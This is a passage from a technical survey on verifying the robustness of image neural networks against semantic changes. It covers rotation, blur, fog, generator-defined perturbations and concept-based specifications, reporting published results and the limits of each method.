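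The size of the pieces matters too. Equal pieces waste time where the proof is easy, and splitting only after a failure wastes time on pieces that are too large. In 2022, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, presented VeeP, which chooses each piece from its experience with the previous ones. They observed that on large networks the time to verify a piece of width δ grows roughly like e^(βδ), so the width proved per second behaves like

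V(δ) = α δ e^(−βδ).

This is greatest at δ = 1/β. VeeP estimates α and β as it runs, predicts the margin at each width, and picks the fastest width with a positive predicted margin. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because an ordinary verifier still checks each piece.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with networks up to the size of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP verified on average 96% of the width of the largest certifiable range within 29 minutes, while earlier splitting methods verified 73% within 58 minutes. For example, if an image keeps its label for hue shifts of up to 50 degrees, 96% means a proof up to 48 degrees. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as splitting the range after failed proofs and 10.2 times as fast as splitting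 it into equal pieces.

### Rotation and interpolation

To compute a pixel of a rotated image, a program turns the pixel's position back by the angle and looks up the original image there. The position usually falls between four original pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of them, a step called interpolation. The weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and the program uses a different set of four pixels when the position crosses into another square of the grid. As the angle changes, each pixel's value therefore follows its own curve, with bends and kinks.

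A verifier could bound the sine, the products and the sums one after another, but each step adds looseness. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treated the whole calculation as one function of the angle. Their system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. They illustrate the lower line with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees):

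1. DeepG computes the pixel at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians its values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It finds the line that lies as close as possible below these points, 1.07 − 0.90φ. The curve may still dip below this line between the samples.
3. It bounds the largest dip. A limit on how fast the curve can change shows how far the curve can fall on either side of a computed point, and DeepG subdivides the range until this estimate is within a tolerance of 0.02. The result is a dip of 0.08.
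4. It lowers the line by 0.08 plus the tolerance, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is below the curve at every angle in the range.

The same procedure gives an upper line. The verifier receives both lines for every pixel as functions of the same φ, so each pixel can vary independently of the others only within the narrow gap between its two lines.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network classified correctly, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds on the pixels. When Balunović and colleagues combined scaling of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5 degrees and small changes of contrast and brightness, DeepG certified only 34.0%. A random search found no misclassified version of any of the images, so most of the failures to certify probably come from loose bounds rather than real errors.

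Training also made a large difference. For shifts of up to two pixels, including fractions of a pixel, DeepG certified 12% of the images on a normally trained network and 77% on a network of the same design whose training included shifted images and adversarial pixel noise.

Later work made the bounds tighter or faster to compute. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced each straight line with a bent one, which follows the curve more closely but takes longer to process. The strongest recent results for rotation are in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, a team at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that wants to verify networks for detecting runways. They noticed that the best line in DeepG's second step must touch at least one of the sampled points. Their tool, Super-DeepG,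 can therefore try every sampled point with a short formula instead of solving an optimisation problem for each pixel, and a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once.

With the MNIST rotations split into one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 211 seconds, which makes Super-DeepG 526 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor. Both tools certified 98 of 100 digits, which was every digit the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, both certified 65 of 100 photographs. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly without rotation.

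Super-DeepG also handles TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, which DeepG could not handle. It certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in under four seconds each, on a network not trained to withstand rotation. This is progress in scale, but the classifiers and images are still small.

### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) varied only the size of the kernel, which is a whole number, so it could check every case by running the network. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the strength of the blur vary continuously. Their kernel is

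K(z) = A z + B,

where A and B are fixed grids of numbers. At z = 0 the kernel leaves the image alone, and at z = 1 it applies the full blur. For a diagonal camera shake across three pixels, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each. If the centre pixel is 0.9 and the neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, the blurred pixel is

0.9(1 − 2z/3) + 0.3(z/3) + 0.6(z/3) = 0.9 − 0.3z.

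This makes every pixel a linear function of z, so a single linear layer in front of the classifier represents the blur exactly and adds no looseness.

An earlier method bounded each pixel by the minimum and maximum of its neighbourhood and gave the verifier the resulting box. It covered every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1, but Brückner and Lomuscio could not prove any property with it on their networks. Their method proved most properties for small kernels and weak blurs, and some for large kernels.

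The formula only approximates camera shake. At z = 0.5 with a nine-pixel kernel, the result is half the sharp image plus half a nine-pixel smear, like a double exposure. A real shake of half the length would give only a shorter smear. The formula also fixes the direction of the shake, so a proof for shakes at 0 and 45 degrees does not cover one at 30, as Duong, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026). Their tool, VeriDou, gives each weight in the kernel its own range and can add independent noise to every pixel. This combined set of changes produced counterexamples for 65% to 99% of the properties on networks that had seemed highly robust under the narrower formulas.

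Those numbers partly reflect how many images the wider set includes beyond true blurs. For shakes between 0 and 45 degrees, Duong and colleagues let eleven weights vary separately between 0 and 1/5. The weights of a true blur add up to 1, but these can add up to anything from 0 to 2.2, so the set includes images that are far too dark or too bright. The researchers counted only counterexamples that scored as close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity, which removes the most extreme cases. The remaining counterexamples are real errors of the network, but a shaking camera would not necessarily trigger them.

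### Certificates from random parameters

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that applies many random changes to the image, runs the original network on each version and returns the most common label. It doesn't require bounds on the network. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) applies the technique to image transformations by randomising a parameter such as an angle, rather than adding noise to each pixel.

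Suppose the random parameter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct label with probability p. If someone has already changed the image by an amount r, the bell curve moves by r, and the probability of the correct label can fall at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The correct label keeps its majority as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 10 degrees and p = 0.9, the limit is 10 × 1.28, or about 12.8 degrees.

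The argument assumes that two changes in a row have the same effect as a single combined change. This is true of brightness shifts, except where pixel values are clipped. Rotating an image twice means interpolating it twice, which blurs it slightly more than a single rotation would, so a certificate for rotation must also allow for that difference.

Because the method only runs the network, it can handle networks far too large for bound propagation. But p must be estimated from a sample, so the certificate is statistical. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier needs many runs for each decision. Cohen and colleagues ruled smoothing out for their aircraft work because they require deterministic guarantees. The choice of σ is also a compromise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2026) explains, for pixel noise, that small noise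 gives high accuracy only for small certified changes, and large noise only for large ones. It proposes choosing the noise separately for each input.

### What the formula covers

A formula defines the set of images exactly, so a deterministic proof holds for every image that the formula produces in the stated range. The set also contains at least one real input, because the formula returns the original photograph at κ = 0.

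Few real changes have such a formula, however. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze as

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its density. Every pixel fades by the same proportion, whereas real haze hides a distant hill more than a nearby car. Even rotation is only approximate, since a camera that turns records new parts of the scene at the corners, where the formula has to invent something. No formula of this kind turns a head or changes a facial expression, because the photograph doesn't contain what the new view would reveal.

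Sometimes an accurate formula exists but verifiers cannot use it. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, had the sensor manufacturer's model of how the optics blur a distant fire. The model was too non-linear for current verifiers, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it from four numbers: two for position, one for the spread of the blur and one for the intensity of the target. They judge the imitation error negligible next to the sensor's noise. They may well be right, but the proof covers only the imitated blur, and its match to the manufacturer's model was measured rather than proved.

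Each proof also covers only one image. Super-DeepG's 98 certificates for rotated digits apply to 98 particular digits and no others. Certification takes less than half a second per digit, so a system could certify each new image as it arrives. This would show that rotation doesn't change the label, but not that the label is correct, since a network can misclassify a digit in the same way at every angle.

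## Changes of an image that a generative model describes

Unlike a formula, a generator can turn the head in a photograph, because it has learned from many faces how heads look from different angles. Generators can also learn to add fog, wear away road markings and make other changes for which nobody has a good formula. However, the generator then defines the perturbation set, so every proof depends on what it learned.

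### Joining a generator to the network under test

The construction resembles the extra layers of Semantify-NN, with a trained generator in place of the formula. If g turns a latent code z into an image and f is the network under test, feeding the output of g into f gives a single larger network,

h(z) = f(g(z)).

A verifier can then analyse h over a box of codes, with only the few numbers in z as inputs.

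Serrano and colleagues used this construction to check a network that estimates the distance from a car to a lane marker. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They described the scene by two variables, the distance d to the marker and the yaw angle θ between the car and the marker.
2. They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator, each labelled with its d and θ, and reduced them to black and white at 16 by 16 pixels.
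3. They trained a generator to draw the image from d and θ. Separately, they trained the estimator to recover d from the image.
4. They joined the two networks and divided a region of distances and angles into a grid of 400 cells. Each cell spans about 13 centimetres and 0.6 degrees.
5. For each cell, they asked a solver to prove that |f(g(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 for every d and θ in the cell, with distances in metres.

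The solver proved the property in 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56 and left 126 undecided. Plotting these results on the grid shows where the estimator works. The counterexamples lie close to the marker at negative yaw angles and about three metres away at positive ones. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so a program can use it to request more training images for that position without anyone inspecting the generated image.

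A proof of this property, unlike a certificate for rotation or blur, shows that the estimate is right, at least "modulo the learned decoder", because the true distance is an input to the generator. The generator's images scored 0.823 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The generator and the estimator were also trained on the same 10,000 images. If a situation is missing from those images, neither network has learned it, and the map does not show the gap.

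The method was slow. The solver needed 208 hours for networks with one or two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues cut gaps of varying width into the lane marker and let the generator learn an extra latent variable for the width, without labels. At first this variable could also pick up information about the viewpoint, so they had to shrink the network that computes it from the training images until changing the variable altered the gap but not the viewpoint. With a wider tolerance of 0.5 metres and a new estimator, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided.

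### An aircraft that steers by camera

A network's error on one image may do no harm if the controller corrects it a moment later. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore verified a whole control loop in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Their generator produces an 8-by-16-pixel image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables with no assigned meaning, which account for the remaining variation.

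The verifier first bounds the steering commands the network can give for a small range of positions and headings. A model of the aircraft's motion then shows every position the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this for all ranges, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre line.

Their generator did not take weather, time of day or other traffic as inputs. Katz and colleagues proposed a recall measure to estimate how much of the plausible variation the generator covers. Missing variation matters more in a control loop than in a single image, because one unusual camera image could trigger a steering command outside the proved bounds, and the proof about every later position relies on those bounds.

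### Learned fog and false counterexamples

Following Wong and Kolter's conditional autoencoders, Wu and colleagues used generators that take a photograph and change it, whereas the generators for the lane marker and the runway draw a scene from scratch. The verified set contains every version of the photograph whose code lies within δ standard deviations of the centre of the learned distribution.

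Such generators usually end in a layer of sigmoid functions, which keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. A small colour photograph needs 3,072 of them. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid has no straight pieces that a verifier could treat exactly, so the verifier has to enclose the curve between straight lines. The space between these lines includes values that the sigmoid never takes.

Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between −4 and 4. A common choice of upper line allows an output of up to 0.91 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0.5. The verifier may then report a "counterexample" in which this pixel is 0.9. Wu and colleagues check each reported counterexample against the real sigmoids. If it is false, they add a bent line that touches the curve at the offending input, which for the example is

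output ≤ 0.5 + 0.12 × input, for inputs below 0

output ≤ 0.5 + 0.25 × input, for inputs above 0

(with the first slope rounded). The false value of 0.9 is now impossible, and the verifier runs again. Each bent line creates new cases to split, so the method adds bent lines only where a false counterexample has appeared. It starts with a limit of 30 bent lines and doubles the limit in each round.

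The gain was modest. For one pair of networks, the average provable range of fog was δ = 0.219 with straight lines alone, 0.273 when the verifier also split the ReLUs, and 0.287 with the bent lines.

Wu and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of images with a proof.

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
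|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, small photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness, small photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, small photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Scale, handwritten digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |

These ranges are small. For their own mixture of corruptions, Wong and Kolter needed a radius of 2.7 to include even a quarter of the encoded image pairs. Radii from two different generators are not strictly comparable, but a δ of 0.5 probably leaves out most real fog. A formula, where one exists, is also much better than a learned generator. Super-DeepG's certificates hold up to a stated angle, whereas a value of δ does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees.

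Training on images from the generator raised the share of sideways-slanted digits for which the verifier proved robustness at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. Two other training methods gave classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on slanted digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% of the images with one and 73.8% with the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on generated images is a poor guide to robustness. Some of the difference in the shares proved may instead come from looser bounds on one of the classifiers.

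### Blaming the right network

The guarantee can only be as good as the generator, but Wu and colleagues argue that a counterexample shows which network is at fault. If the picture is a recognisable foggy truck, the classifier failed, but if it is a grey smear, the generator needs more training on that kind of input. They propose that people review both the generator's images and the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising a specification with the product's engineers.

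After a successful proof, somebody still has to examine the generator directly. In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this by showing online workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asking which was real. The workers did no better than chance for latent changes of up to 1.0, but they were right more than 70% of the time for changes of 4.0 or more. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore recommend reporting verified results only for ranges in which the images look real.

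An online worker's judgment is weak evidence that a generated X-ray is realistic, since a radiologist might notice flaws that a layperson would miss. The test also doesn't measure whether the generator covers the variety of real X-rays, so a generator that always produced the same flawless image would pass.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also checked the labels, using a separate pneumonia detector trained on real patients to classify the generated X-rays. Its output matched the intended diagnosis for 85% of the images at a latent change of 0.5, and for 75% at 2.0. Some of the mismatches must be the detector's errors, but the decline suggests that larger changes sometimes alter the correct diagnosis. If so, a classifier that keeps the same answer over that range would be wrong on some of the images, even though it counts as robust in the proof.

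### Following a line between two codes

Turning a head requires only one varying number, the position along a path from one pose to the other. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as codes e₁ and e₂. They then considered every code on the straight line between them,

e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1.

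The generator turns these codes into a head that appears to rotate from one side to the other. The method became known as GenProve.

A single pass with linear bounds would again cover weighted averages of the images, such as a double exposure of a left-facing and a right-facing head. GenProve avoids these averages by following the line itself through the network. A ReLU layer bends the line only where a neuron switches on or off.

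For example, the first coordinate of the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 2) reaches zero at the midpoint, so a ReLU layer turns the line into two straight pieces, from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and from there to (1, 2). If the network next subtracts the first coordinate from the second, the result rises from 0 to 1 along the first piece and stays at 1 along the second, so it is never negative. A box around the bent line would also contain the point (1, 0), where the difference is −1, so a verifier that used the box could not prove that the result is never negative.

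The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. GenProve therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and keeps the long pieces exact. This allowed Mirman and colleagues to analyse a generator and a face classifier with almost 99,000 neurons in total. The classifier detects 40 attributes, such as baldness or glasses. For one face, they proved that the classifier's output for 32 of the 40 stays the same throughout the turn.

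GenProve can also bound the share of the line on which a property holds. It weights each piece by the share of codes that the piece represents, and the total weight of the pieces that satisfy the property is a lower bound. When Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to one face, the "no beard" detector's answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. These bounds are deterministic, but they describe codes spread evenly along a line, and real faces need not be spread that way.

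### Whether a latent direction has one meaning

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) point out in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that the faces generated along a line between two codes may change in gender as well as pose. The line from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may even pass through a copy rotated by 90 degrees. A proof can therefore fail even if the classifier is not sensitive to pose, and it can succeed without covering all the intended poses.

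A latent space is *disentangled* if each coordinate controls one factor, such as pose or lighting. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot identify such a space. If there are at least two independent factors, infinitely many other sets of coordinates have the same probability distribution, even though each of those coordinates depends on all the original ones.

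A case with two factors shows why. Let z₁ control pose and z₂ control lighting, and let both follow independent standard normal distributions. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. A second generator could convert u₁ and u₂ back to z₁ and z₂ and produce the same images as the first, equally often. No collection of unlabelled images can therefore provide evidence for one generator over the other, even though changing u₁ in the second both turns the head and changes the lighting.

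Under the theorem, separating the factors requires either labels or built-in assumptions about how the factors affect images. Serrano and colleagues had labels for distance and yaw. They had none for the gap in the lane marker, so they limited the network by hand and checked the result. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with existing methods and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

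GCert, a system by Yuan and colleagues, relies mainly on the assumptions that each kind of change corresponds to one direction in the latent space and that the image changes continuously along that direction. To find the directions, GCert calculates how much each pixel changes with a tiny step in each latent coordinate. It then extracts perpendicular directions that have a clear effect on the image. For a collection of high-resolution faces, it found about 35 such directions.

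Perpendicular directions can still mix meanings, as u₁ and u₂ do. GCert assumes that meaningful changes match the directions in which pixels change strongly. This is plausible, but the theorem neither implies nor contradicts it. The calculation also describes only tiny steps from one code, so a direction that opens the eyes at first may do something else further along. GCert has firmer support for changes to one region of the image. A user can mark the region around the eyes, and the method searches for directions that alter those pixels and leave the others nearly fixed.

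To encourage continuity, Yuan and colleagues add a term to the generator's training. They pick two random codes and a third at a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second. The term penalises the distance between the image generated from the third code and a blend of the other two images in the proportions 1 − λ and λ. On its own, this term would favour the overlaid images that GenProve avoids, so the rest of the training has to keep the images realistic.

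Yuan and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as sound and complete for the whole range of changed images. That holds only if the trained generator has both properties, which they tested by sampling. For rotated, shifted, scaled and slanted digits, all 10,000 sampled images per kind of change stayed within the intended limits. The samples make large jumps unlikely, but they do not show that every intermediate angle appears. For changes such as opening the eyes, they had no measured ground truth to compare with.

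Each weather effect needs its own generator, which learns from unmatched collections of images, such as sunny and rainy scenes, and has an input for the strength of the effect. Yuan and colleagues applied this method to 500 dashboard-camera images and a network that chooses the steering angle. At fog strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, they proved that the decision stays the same for 96.2%, 75.2% and 61.7% of the images, respectively. These rates are much higher than the 11 foggy photographs in 100 from Wu and colleagues, but the results aren't directly comparable because only one number varies here and the networks are different. The strength also has no physical unit, so nobody can tell how many metres of road a driver would see at 0.8.

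### Keeping the generator out of the proof

In all these methods the verifier has to carry its bounds through a generator, which expands a few numbers into thousands of pixels, and then through a classifier, which reduces those pixels to an answer. In AuditAI, a system by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the generator and the classifier share one encoder, which turns an image into a latent code. The verifier therefore analyses only the rest of the classifier, which computes the answer from the code.

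This proof is about activations, so a blurry generator no longer weakens it. The generator still matters for the labels, because people use it to see what each latent coordinate does.

The classifier has to be trained together with the shared latent space, and its training rewards provable answers as well as accurate ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the pose coordinate for a network that detects glasses. The share of test images without a proof of the correct answer rose from 1% at a range of 0.5 to 20% at 1.0, 37% at 1.5 and 48% at 2.0. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, the share was 20% at a quarter of the reference range and 89% at the full range.

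Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest that users encode each new image and check whether its pose coordinate lies in a published range. An image can pass this check even though no proof covers its code. Each proof covers only a short interval around the code of one image, with all other coordinates fixed. The published range comes from averaging the ends of many such intervals and widening the result by a standard deviation. Running the verifier again around the new image's code would test that image directly.

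Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also start from the classifier's internal features. They split the classifier into early layers, which compute features, and a task head, which turns the features into a label. They then attach an *encoding head* to the early layers. This small invertible network converts the features into a latent code of the same size. The verifier takes a set of latent codes, runs the encoding head backwards to get the corresponding features, and passes them through the task head. A decoder turns codes into images only for training and for showing counterexamples.

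Hanspal and Lomuscio tested a network that classifies the gender of faces, using 100 lines, each between a face and its mirror image. With a large decoder in the proof, the verifier proved none of the 100 properties, refuted 42 and left 58 undecided after several minutes each. With the encoding head, it decided all of them in about a second or less in most set-ups, and proved between 88 and 99, depending on where they attached the head.

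The two methods check different sets, so the higher numbers do not mean that the classifier became more robust. If the encoding head is a single linear layer, running it backwards turns a straight line between two codes into the straight line between the two photographs' features, whatever the layer has learned. The proof then shows that the task head gives the same answer everywhere on that line. It applies to an image of a half-turned head only if that image's features lie on the line. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how close intermediate views lie to the line for traffic signs, clothing and rendered objects, for which they could produce those views. Most lay much closer than in an untrained latent space. The researchers state that they do not solve the problem of incomplete coverage.

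Their counterexamples also suggest that a picture may not show which network failed. When they decoded the counterexamples for faces into pictures, the full classifier misclassified only 34% of them. The pictures did not faithfully represent the codes given to the task head. A short search near each code always found a picture that the classifier misclassified.

Proofs became much harder when all the latent coordinates could vary at once. In a 32-dimensional latent space, the largest radius that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify was 0.01, and they verified fewer than one property in ten at that radius.

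### Studies since 2025

The cGAN results in the 2026 verification competition show that verifiers now handle much larger combined networks than those that took Serrano and colleagues 208 hours. Newer studies use this capacity for other tasks.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verify networks that steer a simulated car. Their method, SEVIN, encodes camera images into an eight-dimensional latent space and groups the codes by the correct control action. It then encloses each group in a convex polytope, the smallest shape without dents that contains the chosen codes. For example, the verifier checks that the controller turns left for every image the decoder generates from the left-turn polytope. To cover blur and brightness changes, Parameshwaran and Wang add altered images to the training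 data and build new polytopes.

SEVIN's latent coordinates are unnamed, and each polytope gets its meaning from a control action. This is useful only if every code in the left-turn polytope decodes to a scene that calls for a left turn. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that it does because the decoder is continuous and the polytope consists of weighted averages of left-turn codes. Continuity doesn't guarantee this, since a path between the codes for two left bends could pass through the code for a straight road. They also assume that the controller reacts almost identically to an original image and its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%. A difference that small on sample images is encouraging, but it doesn't bound the difference on new ones.

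Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, study a generator that produces noise instead of images. In semantic communication, a transmitter encodes an image as a short latent code and sends only the code by radio. The receiver decodes it, and a classifier labels the result. An attacker can add the generated noise to the signal. Le and colleagues calculate a range that contains everything the generator can produce under a power limit, and then verify the encoder, decoder and classifier together.

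Whether generated images match real ones matters little here, because the decoder is part of the working system and the classifier receives exactly what the decoder produces. The proofs also cover any noise within the calculated range, not just noise from the generator used in the study. Le and colleagues proved 263 of 600 properties. They proved half of the properties for codes of 16 numbers, but nearly all of those for codes of 64 numbers were open to attack or undecided. Each proof covers only small changes to a particular transmitted image.

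All of these generators generate an image, or a noise pattern, in a single pass. Diffusion models, which produce most of today's realistic synthetic images, start from random noise and remove it over many passes. Nobody appears to have published a deterministic proof over the latent codes of such a model. Such a proof would be difficult for Stable Diffusion, for example, an open model from 2022 that starts from 16,384 random numbers and typically runs a network of about 860 million parameters dozens of times. Bounds would loosen with every pass, and the starting noise has no small set of named variables to vary.

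Diffusion models do have a role in randomised smoothing. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses one to remove noise from images before classification. Its certificates are statistical and cover small pixel changes rather than fog or pose. Researchers could also train a small single-pass generator to imitate a diffusion model, as the veriFIRE researchers did with their model of a lens, but a proof would again cover only the imitation.

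## Properties stated in concepts read from inside the network

One can verify how a driving network behaves on right-hand bends using either a generator trained to draw them or a classifier trained to recognise them. With the classifier, the property becomes "whenever the classifier detects a right-hand bend, the planned path does not go left". This proof does not need generated images, but it is only useful if the classifier detects the bends.

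### A classifier attached to the last layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a network developed by Audi. The network takes camera images and computes the next point a car should drive to and its orientation there. Such networks are too large for a verifier to analyse from the pixels onwards, so the researchers verified only the last layers.

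As before, let e be the early layers and d the remaining ones, so that f(x) = d(e(x)). Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier c that takes the activation e(x) and answers whether the road bends sharply to the right. Because c and d read the same activation a, the verifier can ignore the early layers and check that

for every a ∈ A, if c(a) = yes, then d(a) does not steer far left.

The result depends on the choice of A. If A contains every possible vector, the proof covers all images, but it must also hold for activations that no image produces. Bounds carried forward from the pixels give a smaller set, but it still allows for images without texture, which experts reject as counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues therefore built A from the activations they recorded on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. For example,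 if a neuron's recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6, A allows any value in that range.

A set built this way may omit the activation of a new image. Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each activation while the car is driving and raises a warning if the activation is outside the set A. The proof then applies to an image only if the monitor raises no warning.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded how much neighbouring neurons differed. Suppose two neurons each range over [0, 1] but never differ by more than 0.2. If leftward steering depends on the first minus the second, the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 1, whereas the extra constraint limits it to 0.2.

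With these constraints, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the classifier detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect a flaw in the network. For some other concepts, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. This limits the method where it would be most useful, because if a network wrongly ignores a hazard, its late layers may contain too little information to state a property about that hazard.

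A program can also check such rules while the network runs, without a proof. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached concept classifiers to object detectors and scored rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". A low score can reveal a pedestrian that the detector missed. With a proof, engineers know before deployment that the rule will hold throughout A, so they don't need to plan for violations there.

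### Concepts as directions in a shared space

Cheng and colleagues needed labelled images for each concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoided this requirement by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors of 512 numbers, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic", the researchers encoded dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and averaged the resulting vectors. They measured the strength of a concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's direction.

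Their specification language has two basic statements. One compares the strengths of two concepts in an image, and the other gives the class that the network predicts. Users can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", for example in

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

The classifier under test was ResNet18, an image network whose activations have nothing to do with CLIP's directions. Mangal and colleagues therefore fitted a map

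r(a) = Ma + b

that takes ResNet18's last activation a as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. They then measured concept strengths on r(a). ResNet18 computes its class scores from a with a single linear layer, and the length of r(a) cancels when one compares two cosines. Every condition is therefore linear in a, and a standard solver can search for a counterexample within seconds.

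The map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. In one case, CLIP correctly classified an image of a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. CLIP's classification method also gave "ship" when applied to the mapped activation. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the map does not match the two spaces faithfully. However, it preserved most of the expected comparisons between concepts, and the researchers tried to prove only those that held on more than 95% of the training images.

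Even these properties held only in small regions. For A, Mangal and colleagues used boxes around recorded activations, first one for a whole class and then about ten smaller ones per class. The smaller boxes satisfied some properties and violated others. Three boxes satisfied every property, but each contained only one activation. When the researchers tested CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

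Boxes in 512 dimensions describe real activations poorly. The difference between two concept strengths is essentially a weighted sum of the coordinates. If each coordinate can shift that sum by 0.01, the box allows a total shift of 5.12, whereas 512 independent shifts in random directions would typically add up to about 0.23. A box can also leave out nearly all real images. The smallest boxes for CLIP extended a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the class average. Only about 20% of normally distributed values fall in that range, so if the coordinates were independent, the box would contain practically no images (a share of 0.2⁵¹²). Even a box extending two standard deviations either side would contain only about one image in 20 billion. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises these shares, but a box can still contain counterexamples and hardly any real images.

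A proof about the last layer also leaves out errors that arise earlier. A follow-up on the same kind of network, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), traced about 90% of the errors under adversarial attack, and about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, to the early layers. The method attributes an error to the early layers when CLIP's classification method gives different labels to the mapped activation and to CLIP's own vector. A poor map would also make these labels differ, so the figures depend on the map being good. Hu and colleagues use statistics rather than proofs, and their runtime check detects errors with about 80% accuracy.

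Even a proof that "wheels" outranks "ears" in every image classified as a truck would not show that the wheels caused the prediction. To test for causes, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase concepts from an activation. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all the others are erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. With 20 concepts, there are about a million combinations. To avoid checking them all, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one, so they can test each candidate set with one run. They support this assumption with experiments, not a proof, and note that erasing one concept can alter others.

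### A second network as the specification

These methods are special cases of a more general idea. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, allow any trained network to appear in a property. If f controls a car and g is a *specification network* that detects stop signs, the property is

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate, for every image x.

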